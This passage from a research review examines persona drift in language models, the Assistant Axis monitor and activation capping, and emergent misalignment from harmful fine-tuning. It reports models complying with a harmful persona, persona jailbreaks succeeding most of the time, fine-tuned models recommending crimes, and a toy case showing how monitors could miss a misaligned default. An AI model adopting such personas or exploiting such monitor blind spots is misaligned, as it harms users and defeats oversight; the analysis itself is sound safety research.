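| GPT-4o mini | Sarcastic | 2.84 | 1.12 | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Sarcastic | 3.80 | 3.65 | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Cold | 2.71 | 1.96 | 72% |
| GPT-4o mini | Cold | 2.61 | 2.12 | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cold | 2.97 | 2.51 | 85% |

All six distances shrank, but by very different amounts. Gemini stayed almost as sarcastic as it began. In a separate test, Reani and colleagues gave the models a persona that told them to be psychologically harmful and sent a single high-risk message about mental health. DeepSeek's service blocked or failed to answer all 100 attempts, and GPT-4o mini refused or overrode the persona every time. Gemini, the model that stayed sarcastic, complied every time. Nobody tested the harmful persona over a long conversation,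 but these results give little reason to expect reversion to protect users from it.

Of these experiments, the cold style comes closest to a good instruction placed over a questionable default. Reani and colleagues cite research linking warm, human-like chatbots to excessive trust and emotional reliance, and a hospital might reasonably ask for a more detached manner. All three models grew warmer despite the instruction, most of all in conversations about mental health, but at least 72% of the distance remained in the late turns. A safety instruction that faded at this rate would be weaker after a hundred turns but would still have much of its effect. However, warmth is at most a mild fault, and a model strongly disposed to manipulate might behave differently.

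There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. The experiment trimmed older text from long conversations, and Reani and colleagues do not say whether the style instruction was always kept. If it was sometimes cut, the loss of style would be unsurprising. The scoring model also saw sample ratings for the same style and stage of conversation, all from an earlier trial of DeepSeek. If sarcasm had faded in that trial, the samples could have lowered the late scores for every model. Gemini's scores stayed flat, however, which suggests that the samples did not dominate the scoring.

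Distance to default cannot distinguish a good default from a bad one, because it shrinks as a persona drifts toward either. The raw scores for the default replies are more informative. They would reveal an abusive assistant, but they might miss a flattering one because it could score high on empathy.

### Models that still report the role

Asking a model about itself can fail to detect reversion to its default persona, and *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) shows why. The study gave seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, personas with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. Each persona then talked with a neutral listener for 18 turns. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in a clinical questionnaire about its symptoms, while Claude, GPT-5.1 and Gemini rated the symptoms visible in the conversation. These three therefore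 rated some of their own conversations. Both scores ran from 0 to 36.

For the high-symptom persona, the self-reported score rose by 0.20 between turns 6 and 18, while the observers' score fell by 3.50. The moderate persona's self-reported score did not change, but its observed score fell by 2.40. The models kept describing themselves as the prompt had, but their behaviour fit that description less and less.

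The same split would be dangerous if the default persona were misaligned. A developer might tell a model to be scrupulous, then ask it late in a conversation whether it still is. On this evidence, the model could answer yes after it had started behaving less scrupulously.

The decline ranged from 1.6 points for Claude to 5.5 for GPT-5.1. These models are newer than the ones Luz de Araujo and colleagues used, so fading had not disappeared by late 2025. But even after the decline, the high-symptom persona scored well above a model with no persona, whose single-turn narratives observers scored at about 2. Eighteen turns may be too few to show where the role ends up. The questionnaires measured only ADHD symptoms, so the results don't show whether any of the defaults was harmful.

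### Why roles fade

The standard explanation for this drift comes from 2024 experiments in which Kenneth Li and colleagues had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other. They attributed the drift partly to attention decay. Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. These influences add up to a fixed total, so every new token competes with the system message. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 200-token system message would get 20% of it in a 1,000-token conversation and 0.2% in a 100,000-token one. Real models spread attention very unevenly, but tokens still compete for it.

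Luz de Araujo and colleagues offer a similar account, in which the growing conversation dilutes the persona's description. Dilution seems to be only a partial explanation, because they found that interviews and task conversations still differed at equal lengths in tokens. An interview adds examples of the character speaking to the context, which may offset the shrinking influence of the system message. Requests for recipes produce replies that sound like the assistant, which the model can then imitate.

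Neither mechanism depends on what the default persona is like, so it is reasonable to expect a model with a misaligned default to revert to it, even without a direct test. This reasoning does not show how fast the model would revert.

### Looking for a steady pull

The numerical example given earlier assumed a steady pull towards the default. To look for such a pull in real conversations, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to their measurements of divergence from GPT-4.1 (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models' predictions agree exactly):

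*D*<sub>t+1</sub> − *D*<sub>t</sub> = *a* + *bD*<sub>t</sub> + noise

If *b* is negative, high readings tend to fall and low ones to rise. The estimated equilibrium is *D* = −*a*/*b*, where the expected change is zero. For Llama 3.1 8B in the rewriting task, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, giving an equilibrium of 20.4. Reminders lowered the estimate to 17.6. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the estimate rose with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7, although Dongre and colleagues describe the downward shift as consistent.

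They also report correlations stronger than −0.7 between the level and the next change, and take these as support for a restoring force. But two of the six correlations are weaker, at −0.54 and −0.32. More importantly, a correlation near −0.7 would appear even without a gradual pull.

Suppose that each reading is an independent draw around a fixed mean, with variance *σ*². The change is the next reading minus the current one. Since the two readings are unrelated, the change has a covariance of −*σ*² with the current reading and a variance of 2*σ*². This gives the slope of −1 mentioned earlier and a correlation of

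−*σ*² / (*σ* × √2 *σ*) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71

By contrast, a model that closed a fifth of the gap each turn, with some random noise, would show a correlation of only about −0.32. So a strong negative correlation is not evidence of slow reversion.

The slopes are hard to reconcile with a smooth return. A slope of −1.43 means that a reading one point above the equilibrium is followed, on average, by one 0.43 points below it. At the steepest fitted slope, −2.44, each swing would be 44% larger than the last, so the divergence would never settle. The most likely cause is sparse data. The rewriting task lasted eight turns, which gives only seven turn-to-turn changes, and all six published correlations are values that seven data points can produce.

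The choice of reference, GPT-4.1 with the user's original goal in its prompt, further limits the experiment. If a model dropped its instructions, divergence might rise and then plateau whether the model returned to its default or became something else. The plateau is therefore evidence that drift stayed bounded over a short conversation, but not that the model had reverted. It also can't be used to distinguish a good default from a bad one. Using the tested model with an empty system message as the reference would at least test for reversion.

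### Defaults that move

The default persona that assigned personas drift toward can itself shift. Ding and colleagues found this when they put unrelated questions into long programming sessions. They also asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of equal length, to separate the effect of the session's content from the effect of its length.

The shift was already present at the first measurement in each session, and it did not build up steadily. Some models changed almost at once and others after tens of steps. Programming tools periodically replace old parts of a session with a summary to save space, but this barely changed the drift on average (−0.03 on the 0-to-3 scale across 169 replacements). A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the assistant's usual manner in nearly all the models tested.

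If a role fades halfway through a programming session, the model would therefore return to this shifted default. But Ding and colleagues measured shifts in tone and stated preferences, so a manipulative model that politely denied having preferences would get the top score on their scale.

The size of the shift is also uncertain. All 23 models in the comparison read a session that Claude had written, so some may have picked up Claude's voice. In a larger analysis of 57 sessions, the main judge found an average shift of 0.165, but five judges disagreed about its direction, and their pooled estimate was about 1% of the scale. Newer models vary widely. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly shifted at all.

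The other speaker can also influence a model's behavior. Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations ended in a region characteristic of that model, according to an automatic comparison of the texts. The pattern remained when the models were not assigned sides. This is consistent with the idea that training gives a model its own attractor.

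When different models talked to each other, each drew the other away from those regions. Ko and Geiping measured this pull with the kind of projection used for persona directions. A score of 0 means that a model moved no further towards its partner's usual endpoint than it did when talking to a copy of itself, and 1 means that it moved the full distance. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. The models also moved a long way in directions unrelated to the partner's endpoint, so the score captures only part of the change.

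Some undesirable behavior also spread between models. The partners of GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash Lite became more flattering than they were when talking with copies of themselves. A model with a good default could therefore pick up a fault from a persistent partner whose default is bad. When models were assigned a position to defend, several softened towards neutrality whichever side they had, while Grok 4.1 kept to an extreme stance throughout.

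Comparing the texts would not show whether a model's usual endpoint was safe. Scores for traits such as flattery could reveal some faults in a default persona, but Ko and Geiping did not test for deception or harmful intent. Conversations between two models may also be a poor guide to conversations with people, who bring up new subjects and lose patience.

### The missing experiment

All six of these studies used ordinary chat models released by companies or laboratories. None took a model with a known bad default, gave it a good system message, and followed it through a long conversation. The prediction that good instructions will gradually lose their effect on such a model is based on the mechanisms above and on mild cases like the cold assistant.

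Researchers could test for this drift directly by cutting saved conversations. They could train one copy of a model to pressure customers into purchases and leave another unchanged, then run both through the same hundred rounds of ordinary requests, with and without the instruction "never push a user towards a purchase". At each cut, they would ask for advice about a possible purchase and score what the model did, since its description of itself could stay the same while its behavior changed.

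Suppose that at the start, the altered copy applied pressure in 60% of its answers without the instruction and 5% with it. If the rate with the instruction had risen to 38% by the last cut while the rate without it stayed at 60%, the model would have closed 33 of the 55 points between them, or 60% of the gap. If the rate with the instruction had stayed at 5%, a simple prohibition would have held up much better than a fictional character. The unchanged copy would show whether long conversations make any model apply more pressure.

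The first cut would matter as much as the last, because training a model to pressure customers might also make it worse at following instructions in general. If the altered copy ignored the prohibition from its first answer onward, the instruction would have failed before any drift began, and reminders would probably not help.

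## Activation measurements: what the Assistant Axis can and cannot detect

Experiments that score only a model's text can miss a change of persona that has not yet affected its answers. Activations might reveal the change earlier. Lu and colleagues measured them along the Assistant Axis, which runs from role-played characters to a model's default persona. A position on this axis indicates how closely a model resembles its own default, but not whether that default is good.

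### Building the axis

Lu and colleagues applied the same procedure to three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

1. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to draw up 275 roles, such as editor, jester, oracle and ghost, with five system messages for each. They also generated 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work.
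2. Each model answered every question under each of a role's five system messages, giving 1,200 responses per role. For the default persona, it answered the same questions once with no system message and four times with neutral ones such as "Respond as yourself".
3. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether each response adopted the role fully, partly or not at all. Lu and colleagues discarded the responses that did not adopt it, and roles with too few usable responses.
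4. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of the remaining responses, keeping full and partial adoption separate. A role could therefore have two vectors, one for each.
5. They averaged the vectors of the fully adopted roles and subtracted the result from the average default activation.

In symbols, the axis is

*v* = *a*<sub>default</sub> − (1/*N*) Σ *a*<sub>i</sub>

where *a*<sub>i</sub> is the full-adoption vector for role *i* and *N* is the number of roles that have one. Projecting a new response onto *v* gives its position. A high position means that the response resembles the default.

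In each of the three models, Lu and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the role vectors differ most. The leading direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, and the default persona lay almost at the evaluator and consultant end. The Assistant Axis points roughly the same way, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 would mean identical directions). However, the persona directions together accounted for only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat replies. Much of the rest probably reflects the replies' topics and wording.

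Steering models along the axis changed their behaviour. When a system message told Qwen to be an economist, it still said that Alibaba had developed it, but when it was also steered away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering models towards the assistant end made them less likely to comply with jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89% of the time, while the same questions with no persona led to harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time.

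Sounding like an assistant did not always make an answer safe, though. In one published example, Qwen was given the role of a human trafficker in the system message, and the user asked how it chose its victims. When steered towards the assistant persona, Qwen wrote in the bland style of a recruitment guide but still mentioned identifying people who might be vulnerable.

### Where models depart from their defaults

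Lu and colleagues used measurements on this axis to find that models departed from the default persona in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI, but not in coding or writing. They simulated 100 conversations in each of the four areas and repeated the experiment with three models playing the user. The pattern held for all three tested models, whichever model played the user, although Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing tasks, perhaps because users asked it for particular literary voices.

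Lu and colleagues' coding result seems to conflict with that of Ding and colleagues, who found that many models sounded less like assistants after long programming sessions. But Lu and colleagues stopped after 15 turns, whereas the sessions Ding and colleagues collected ran to as many as 2,484 user turns. Ding and colleagues also scored only the text of replies, and they say they do not assume that any underlying persona state had changed. A model could start naming its favourite programming language without moving far along the axis. Measuring both the text and the model's position on the axis in the same session would show whether this happens.

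Lu and colleagues then tested whether distance from the assistant predicts harmful answers. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to create 2,750 conversation openings, and followed each opening with 440 harmful requests. The first reply's position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful answers to the second message (r = 0.39 to 0.52), so position accounted for only about 15 to 27% of the variation in that rate.

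Much of the remaining variation depended on which character the model was playing. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Replies near the assistant end rarely led to harm, as expected of models whose defaults refuse most harmful requests. In a model with a harmful default, the same position would not be evidence of safety.

### One return to the assistant

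Most of the paper's evidence is about models departing from their default persona. Its claim of an "Assistant attractor", which could be read as evidence that models return to that default when left alone, rests on a single case study.

In that conversation, a jailbreak told Qwen to act as an information broker who helps people trade on inside information, and Qwen's position on the axis dropped. Questions about the broker's background lowered it further, but ordinary requests, such as how a hobby trader should research investments, raised it. After Qwen answered several such requests, its position returned to the normal range for the assistant. When the user then asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered the earlier questions with unethical information.

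The user's ordinary requests brought the model back, so the case does not show what would have happened if the user had kept asking the broker about his business. It also does not show a complete return, because Qwen still helped with the passport in the other half of the reruns, even though its position looked normal. The passport question came only at the end, so the question itself may have caused some of the refusals.

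#### Resetting or a slow pull

A separate analysis suggests that the requests mattered so much because each one set the model's position afresh. Lu and colleagues turned 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and used them to predict the position of the reply that followed. The latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variance in position (an *R*² of 0.53 to 0.77), but for only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. The strong effect of the latest message fits this explanation better than a slow movement towards the default, in which the model's position should depend heavily on where it had been a turn earlier.

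The 10% figure may seem to contradict this, because a message that sets the new position should also help to predict the change. A short calculation shows that it doesn't have to. Suppose that every message fully resets the position, apart from independent noise. The change between two replies then depends on two messages, and the latest is only one of them. If *ρ* is the correlation between the effects of successive messages, the latest message explains this share of the variance in the change:

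(1 − *ρ*)²*R*² / (2 − 2*ρR*²)

If messages are unrelated (*ρ* = 0), the share is half of *R*², or roughly 27 to 39%. But people tend to stay on a subject, and if *R*² is 0.65 and *ρ* is 0.56, the share falls to 10%. Both results are therefore compatible with complete resetting.

The analysis still does not prove it. The messages came from all four kinds of conversation, so the prediction may have relied partly on whether a conversation was about therapy. Predicting each position from the latest message and the previous position together would be a better test.

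If resetting is the main mechanism, a good instruction given to a model with a misaligned default might fail suddenly, instead of decaying gradually as in the earlier numerical example. The model could follow the instruction while the user discussed it, then revert to its default behavior as soon as the user asked for an ordinary task. This would fit Luz de Araujo and colleagues' finding that characters faded sooner during everyday requests than during interviews.

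### What remains of the assistant during role-play

A single position on an axis can't show which parts of the assistant a model keeps when it plays a character. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues studied this with sparse autoencoders in *Many Are My Names* (2026). A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set. These directions are called features, and many of them correspond to something a person can recognise, such as dogs or a formal tone.

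Danilov and colleagues had Gemma 3 4B reply to emotional messages as itself and as four characters: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. In another condition, the model wrote stories. The researchers then amplified and suppressed individual features to find out what each one did.

Features that produce the assistant's habits, such as offering help, often stayed active when the model role-played characters. They were active in 82% of default replies on average and 57% of replies in character. One feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for all four characters, including a dog. These features were almost entirely absent when the model wrote about characters in a story. The main findings also held in Llama 3.1 8B.

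This supports the earlier suggestion that a fault in a misaligned default could be present under an assigned persona from the first reply, which would leave little drift to observe. However, Danilov and colleagues used models with no known misalignment, short replies and one-line character descriptions. A detailed system message might displace more of the default.

Amplifying some features in an early layer brought the assistant persona back even after the model had started speaking in character, but only when the amplification covered at least part of the user's next message. This is some further evidence that the model returns to the assistant persona while it processes a request.

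Danilov and colleagues also identified a departure from the default persona that they call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model speaks as a character instead of describing one. One of its features was active in 4% of default replies overall, but in 23% of replies to messages expressing stress. In those replies, the assistant sometimes used theatrical language and stage directions.

A small follow-up experiment ran 12 emotional and 12 neutral conversations with each model, each ten turns long. In the emotional conversations, Gemma entered the immersive state immediately and stayed there, while Llama began at zero and reached the level typical of role-play by the fourth turn. Both models stayed near zero in the neutral conversations. A monitor designed to catch gradual change would have missed Gemma's shift. The state is not harmful in itself, and in three of the emotional conversations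 Llama kept repeating safety refusals.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues used the axis to prevent departure as well as to measure it. Their method, activation capping, changes an activation *h* as follows:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection of the activation onto it, and *τ* is the lowest projection allowed, so the method sets a floor despite its name. If *τ* is 4 and the projection is 6, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the projection is 1, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds three units in the direction of the assistant.

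The researchers set the capping threshold *τ* at the 25th percentile of positions across their default and role-play responses because that best balanced safety and ability. They say the average default response also lies near this value. That is puzzling unless they counted percentiles down from the assistant end, because the default sits at that end of the range of roles. Capping one layer had little useful effect, so they capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They did not report capping results for Gemma.

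Capping cut the rate of harmful responses to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary of the research gives the reduction as roughly 50%. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold using the same tests, so the method may work less well against new jailbreaks. Given the original success rate of these jailbreaks, about a quarter to a third would still succeed after a 60% cut.

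Replaying conversations with capping produced clearer improvements. Qwen had called a user with growing delusions about AI a "pioneer of the new kind of mind", but it responded to the same messages more cautiously when capped. A capped model asked to play an information broker still accepted the role, but either refused unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

In all of these cases, capping made the model safer because it held the model close to a fairly safe default. Without a jailbreak, the three models gave harmful answers to only 0.5 to 4.5% of the test questions. The capping formula keeps a model near whatever persona Lu and colleagues' procedure recorded as the default, whether or not that persona is safe.

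### A toy case with a misaligned default

A simplified example with invented numbers shows what happens when the default is bad. Suppose activations have just two coordinates, the first for assistant-likeness and the second for malice. The average role-played character is at (0, 0). An aligned model's default is at (5, 0), and harmful training has produced a second model whose default is at (5, 3).

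The aligned model's axis runs from (0, 0) to (5, 0), so its unit vector is (1, 0). Projecting onto this vector keeps the first coordinate and ignores the second. Both defaults score 5, so a developer who monitored the second model with the aligned model's axis would see nothing wrong.

Extracting a new axis from the misaligned model makes the problem worse, because the new axis partly measures malice. It runs from (0, 0) to (5, 3), a length of √34, or about 5.83. Scaled to unit length, it is (0.857, 0.514).

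| State | Coordinates | Score on aligned model's axis | Score on misaligned model's axis | Malice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average role | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aligned default | (5, 0) | 5 | 4.29 | 0 |
| Misaligned default | (5, 3) | 5 | 5.83 | 3 |
| More malicious assistant | (5, 5) | 5 | 6.86 | 5 |

On its own axis, the misaligned default scores 5.83 and the aligned state only 4.29, so good behaviour now looks like drift. Suppose a system message telling the model to respect users' choices moves it from (5, 3) to (5, 0). The monitor would report a departure from the default. As the instruction lost its effect, the score would climb back to 5.83, and the warning would stop as the malice returned. A state more malicious than the default would appear even more assistant-like.

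Capping would then reinforce the problem. If the threshold is the misaligned default's score of 5.83, the aligned state falls short by 1.54. The formula adds 1.54 × (0.857, 0.514), or about (1.32, 0.79), which moves the model to (6.32, 0.79) and adds malice to a state that had none. Capping with the aligned model's axis at a threshold of 5 would avoid this, but it would leave the misaligned default unchanged.

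#### Comparing checkpoints

A developer can see the difference by comparing the two models directly. Subtracting (5, 0) from (5, 3) gives (0, 3), a difference only in malice. Lu and colleagues suggest similar future work that would track how training data move a model through persona space. The comparison requires a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model, from before the harmful training. If the default was already bad in every available checkpoint, the developer has no good model to compare against.

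Real training also changes many things at once. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared checkpoints of Qwen 2.5 models before and after training on insecure code. With a light form of fine-tuning, the models moved slightly along a direction for a misaligned persona, with cosines of 0.11 to 0.15, while training on secure code produced almost no movement along it. Full fine-tuning moved models slightly against that direction whether the code was secure or not. A developer can therefore easily find a difference between checkpoints but still struggle to tell whether the model has become malicious.

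The toy case also assumes that harmful training leaves assistant-likeness and the other characters unchanged. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* reports that such training suppressed features linked to the assistant's identity and amplified deception and manipulation. If the misaligned default were at (4, 3) instead, its score on the aligned model's axis would fall from 5 to 4, which would give developers some warning. The average role could move too, if *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* is right that harmful training can damage a model's ability to play distinct characters. The example therefore shows a possible blind spot that developers should check for, and experiments are needed to measure its size in real models.

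An auditor could also inspect the axis itself for signs of a misaligned default. Lu and colleagues compared it with vectors for 240 traits. In Qwen, "transparent" and "grounded" lay towards the assistant end and "subversive" towards the other. In the toy case, the axis has a cosine of 0 with the malice direction in the aligned model and 0.51 in the misaligned one. An auditor who found deceptiveness or malice at the assistant end would have a reason to distrust the default, even if the model never seemed to drift.

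### Measuring particular traits

Persona vectors avoid some of these problems by measuring a named trait instead of similarity to the default persona. Chen and colleagues introduced them for traits such as sycophancy and making things up. To build a dishonesty vector, researchers would write pairs of system messages, one asking the model to be dishonest and the other to be honest. They would keep the pairs that clearly changed the model's behaviour, then subtract the average activations for the honest responses from the average for the dishonest ones.

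During a conversation, a monitor can project each reply's activations onto the vector and track the score. In the toy case, a malice vector would be (0, 1). The aligned default scores 0 on this vector and the misaligned default scores 3, although both score the same on the aligned model's axis.

A monitor that raises an alarm only when a persona vector score changes would miss a misaligned default, because the score would stay the same from the first reply to the last. Developers therefore need a reference score, for example from a checkpoint they have reason to trust. They also have to decide in advance which trait to measure. A vector for malice might not detect a model that encourages false beliefs out of something closer to eagerness to please. A persona vector also can't detect a disposition in a conversation that never activates it, which limits its use against a model that misbehaves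 only in rare situations.

The version of the model used to extract the vector may also matter. If a model is dishonest by default, its attempts to answer honestly on request may also be dishonest, and the subtraction would then remove some of the signal. Extracting the vector from an earlier checkpoint would avoid this, if the direction still means the same thing after further training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* offers some support for that assumption. It describes a small set of persona directions that existed before harmful fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations throughout training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

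#### Tracking values under pressure

In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) used a related technique to follow values through conversations. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's activations how strongly a text expresses each of ten values. Given a text that expressed a value and one that did not, the probe scored the first higher about 82 to 84% of the time.

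Liscio and colleagues tested Qwen 3 14B and two Llama 3.1 models over ten turns on two trade-offs. The first was between self-direction and security, for example when someone's own wishes conflict with what others expect. The second was between universalism, meaning concern for everyone's welfare, and power. Without steering, all three models leaned towards self-direction and universalism. The researchers then used system messages or activation steering to push the models one way, while a simulated user pushed in the same direction or the opposite one.

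When the system message and the user pushed in opposite directions, the side that agreed with the model's original leaning usually won. The model sometimes drifted away from an instruction even when the user supported it. When the system message told Llama 3.1 8B to favour security and the user also argued for security, the model still moved 1.25 points towards self-direction on a standardised scale between its first and last replies. It moved only 0.33 points that way when neither side was steered, so the general course of the conversations explains only part of the change.

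This is closer than most drift experiments to a good instruction over a bad default, because the instruction opposed a measured leaning in the model. The result suggests that such an instruction can weaken within ten turns. But self-direction and security are both respectable values, and a model may hold to a prohibition on serious harm more firmly than to a preference between them. The size of the effect also varied between models. Models reverted less under direct activation steering than under system messages, but steering in one of the two directions made the conversations less coherent.

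### Constructing a persona and stabilising it

Lu and colleagues distinguish between constructing a persona, which means giving a model a good character, and stabilising it, which means keeping the model in that character. Capping is a form of stabilisation, so if a model flatters people by default, returning it to its typical position on the axis also restores the flattery.

In the Assistant Axis paper, researchers steered two base models towards the assistant end of axes taken from the corresponding chat models. When completing sentences such as "My job is to", the steered models described themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often as having a religious purpose. This suggests that the assistant inherits part of its character from people described in the pre-training text. These professions mostly have good associations, but a therapist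 can foster dependence and a consultant can tell clients what they want to hear.

Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the people who shape the assistant do not fully know who it is, so it matters whether developers examine a default before stabilising it. If they stabilise it first, they may make a bad character harder for users and later instructions to dislodge. They would also see fewer departures from it, and could mistake that consistency for safety.

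## Models trained to have a misaligned default

Most of the evidence so far comes from models whose defaults are fairly well behaved. To study a misaligned default, researchers usually have to create one, and the best-known way is to fine-tune a chat model on a narrow set of harmful answers. The resulting emergent misalignment appears without a system message, so it belongs to the default persona. But a model trained this way still answers most questions acceptably, so it is hard to say what it would revert to in a long conversation.

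### Training data, test questions and rates

In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that training a language model to write insecure code can make it misaligned on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, such as making a file editable by anyone. The answers did not mention the flaws. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, and another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Of the answers that scored at least 50 for coherence, about 20% scored below 30 for alignment and were counted as misaligned. Training on the same requests with secure code did not have this effect.

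Many other kinds of training data also cause broad misalignment. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, researchers at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the incorrect answers in any of these areas made it broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

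The OpenAI team also produced emergent misalignment in a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for incorrect answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example, so the team suspects that training drew on a representation of misaligned behaviour the model already had.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* supports this idea but also complicates it. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B on web documents about subjects such as villains and domination. At most 4.6% of its answers were coherent and misaligned, and in that case about a third were incoherent. When they instead fine-tuned it on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same documents, the rate reached 10.4%, with under 10% incoherent. One interpretation is that fine-tuning attaches a character from pre-training to the assistant's role,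 and that dialogues do this more efficiently. But the language model's phrasing may also explain the difference.

Some of the latest rates come from October 2026. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5 3B, a small model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless recommendations about extreme sports. Each copy then answered 168 prompts on other subjects eight times, giving 1,344 answers per copy. The stricter coherence threshold here was 70. The table compares their results with those of Betley and colleagues and of *Data Attribution*.

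| Model | Harmful training data | Test prompts | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 8 | About 20% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 48 | 6% |
| Four open models, 7B to 27B | Medical, legal or security advice | 8 | 16.7 to 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Medical advice | 168 | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Financial advice | 168 | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Extreme sports advice | 168 | 27.3% |

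These rates depend heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions because those questions drew interesting behaviour. The 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance gave the much lower rate. Haseeb and Tahir's three models also misbehaved more often on a separate set of nine prompts, at rates of 38.9%, 50.7% and 41.7%. A developer therefore can't treat a 30% rate as the chance that a model will misbehave in ordinary use.

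### What a rate of one third could mean

A default that gives misaligned answers a third of the time could be a stable character whose malice shows only on certain questions. It could also be a mixture, in which the model takes on a good character in some conversations and a bad one in others. Or it could be unstable, changing from one answer to the next.

Suppose someone asks such a model ten varied questions in one conversation. A model with one stable character would give bad answers to the same three or so questions every time. A model with a mixture of characters that settles on one at the start would give ten bad answers in a third of conversations and none in the rest. If a model's answers were independent of each other, only (2/3)<sup>10</sup>, or 1.7%, of conversations would contain no bad answers. All three models would score one third in a test that asks each question in a fresh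 chat.

Repeating each question in fresh chats would help to identify a stable character. Haseeb and Tahir's medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time over 168 prompts. If the prompt alone decided whether an answer was misaligned, about 123 prompts would draw no misaligned answers in eight attempts. If every prompt carried the same 26.8% risk, only about 14 would, because 0.732<sup>8</sup> is 0.082. Telling a mixture from an unstable default is harder because it requires asking several questions within the same conversation.

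The published evidence is against the simplest version of a stable character. Haseeb and Tahir built a separate set of 69 prompts, each paired with one aligned and one misaligned answer, both written by the medical model. The same weights and prompt can therefore lead to either kind of answer. Random sampling of words might cause this even in a character with fixed motives, just as a dishonest person doesn't lie at every opportunity. But an observer who saw one good answer would learn little about the next.

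Some evidence also suggests a mixture of personas. The original o3-mini, a reasoning model, often mentioned its role as ChatGPT in the thinking it wrote out before answering. After training on incorrect answers, it named a different character for some prompts, such as a "bad boy persona", "AntiGPT" or "DAN", a character from a well-known jailbreak. A mixture whose balance depends on the question would fit these observations and the varying rates, although a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what determines its answer.

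"Reverting to the default" can mean different things for a model trained to have a misaligned default. If a system message told the model to be honest and then lost its effect, the model might become dishonest on a few subjects, in a few conversations or unpredictably throughout. A developer who tested a handful of long conversations could easily miss dishonesty that was limited to a few subjects or conversations.

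### How the default moves inside the model

Researchers can partly predict from the training data how a model's character will shift. In their July 2025 work on persona vectors, Chen and colleagues introduced a method that projects the training answers onto the vector for a trait and compares the result with the projection of the model's own answers. For example, if the model's answers average 1 on the "evil" vector and the training answers average 4, the difference of 3 is a sign that training will make the model more evil. A developer could use the same measure to screen out harmful examples before training.

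Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied persona vectors to Qwen2.5 14B in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. Fine-tuning on answers written in an evil character moved the model further along the evil vector than fine-tuning on merely incorrect advice did, and the model's behaviour became correspondingly more evil.

How misaligned a model becomes depends on the fine-tuning method as well as the data. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, a light form of fine-tuning on insecure code made 3.4% of Qwen2.5 32B's answers misaligned, while full fine-tuning on the same data made 0.3% misaligned. A screening method based only on the training examples would predict the same shift for both.

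#### A toxic persona grows stronger

To find out what had changed in GPT-4o, the OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into recognisable features. They measured how active each of 2.1 million features was before and after harmful fine-tuning, and picked 1,000 candidates from those whose activity had increased. They then steered the model with each candidate. Ten stood out because strengthening them made the original model misaligned and weakening them made the fine-tuned models better behaved.

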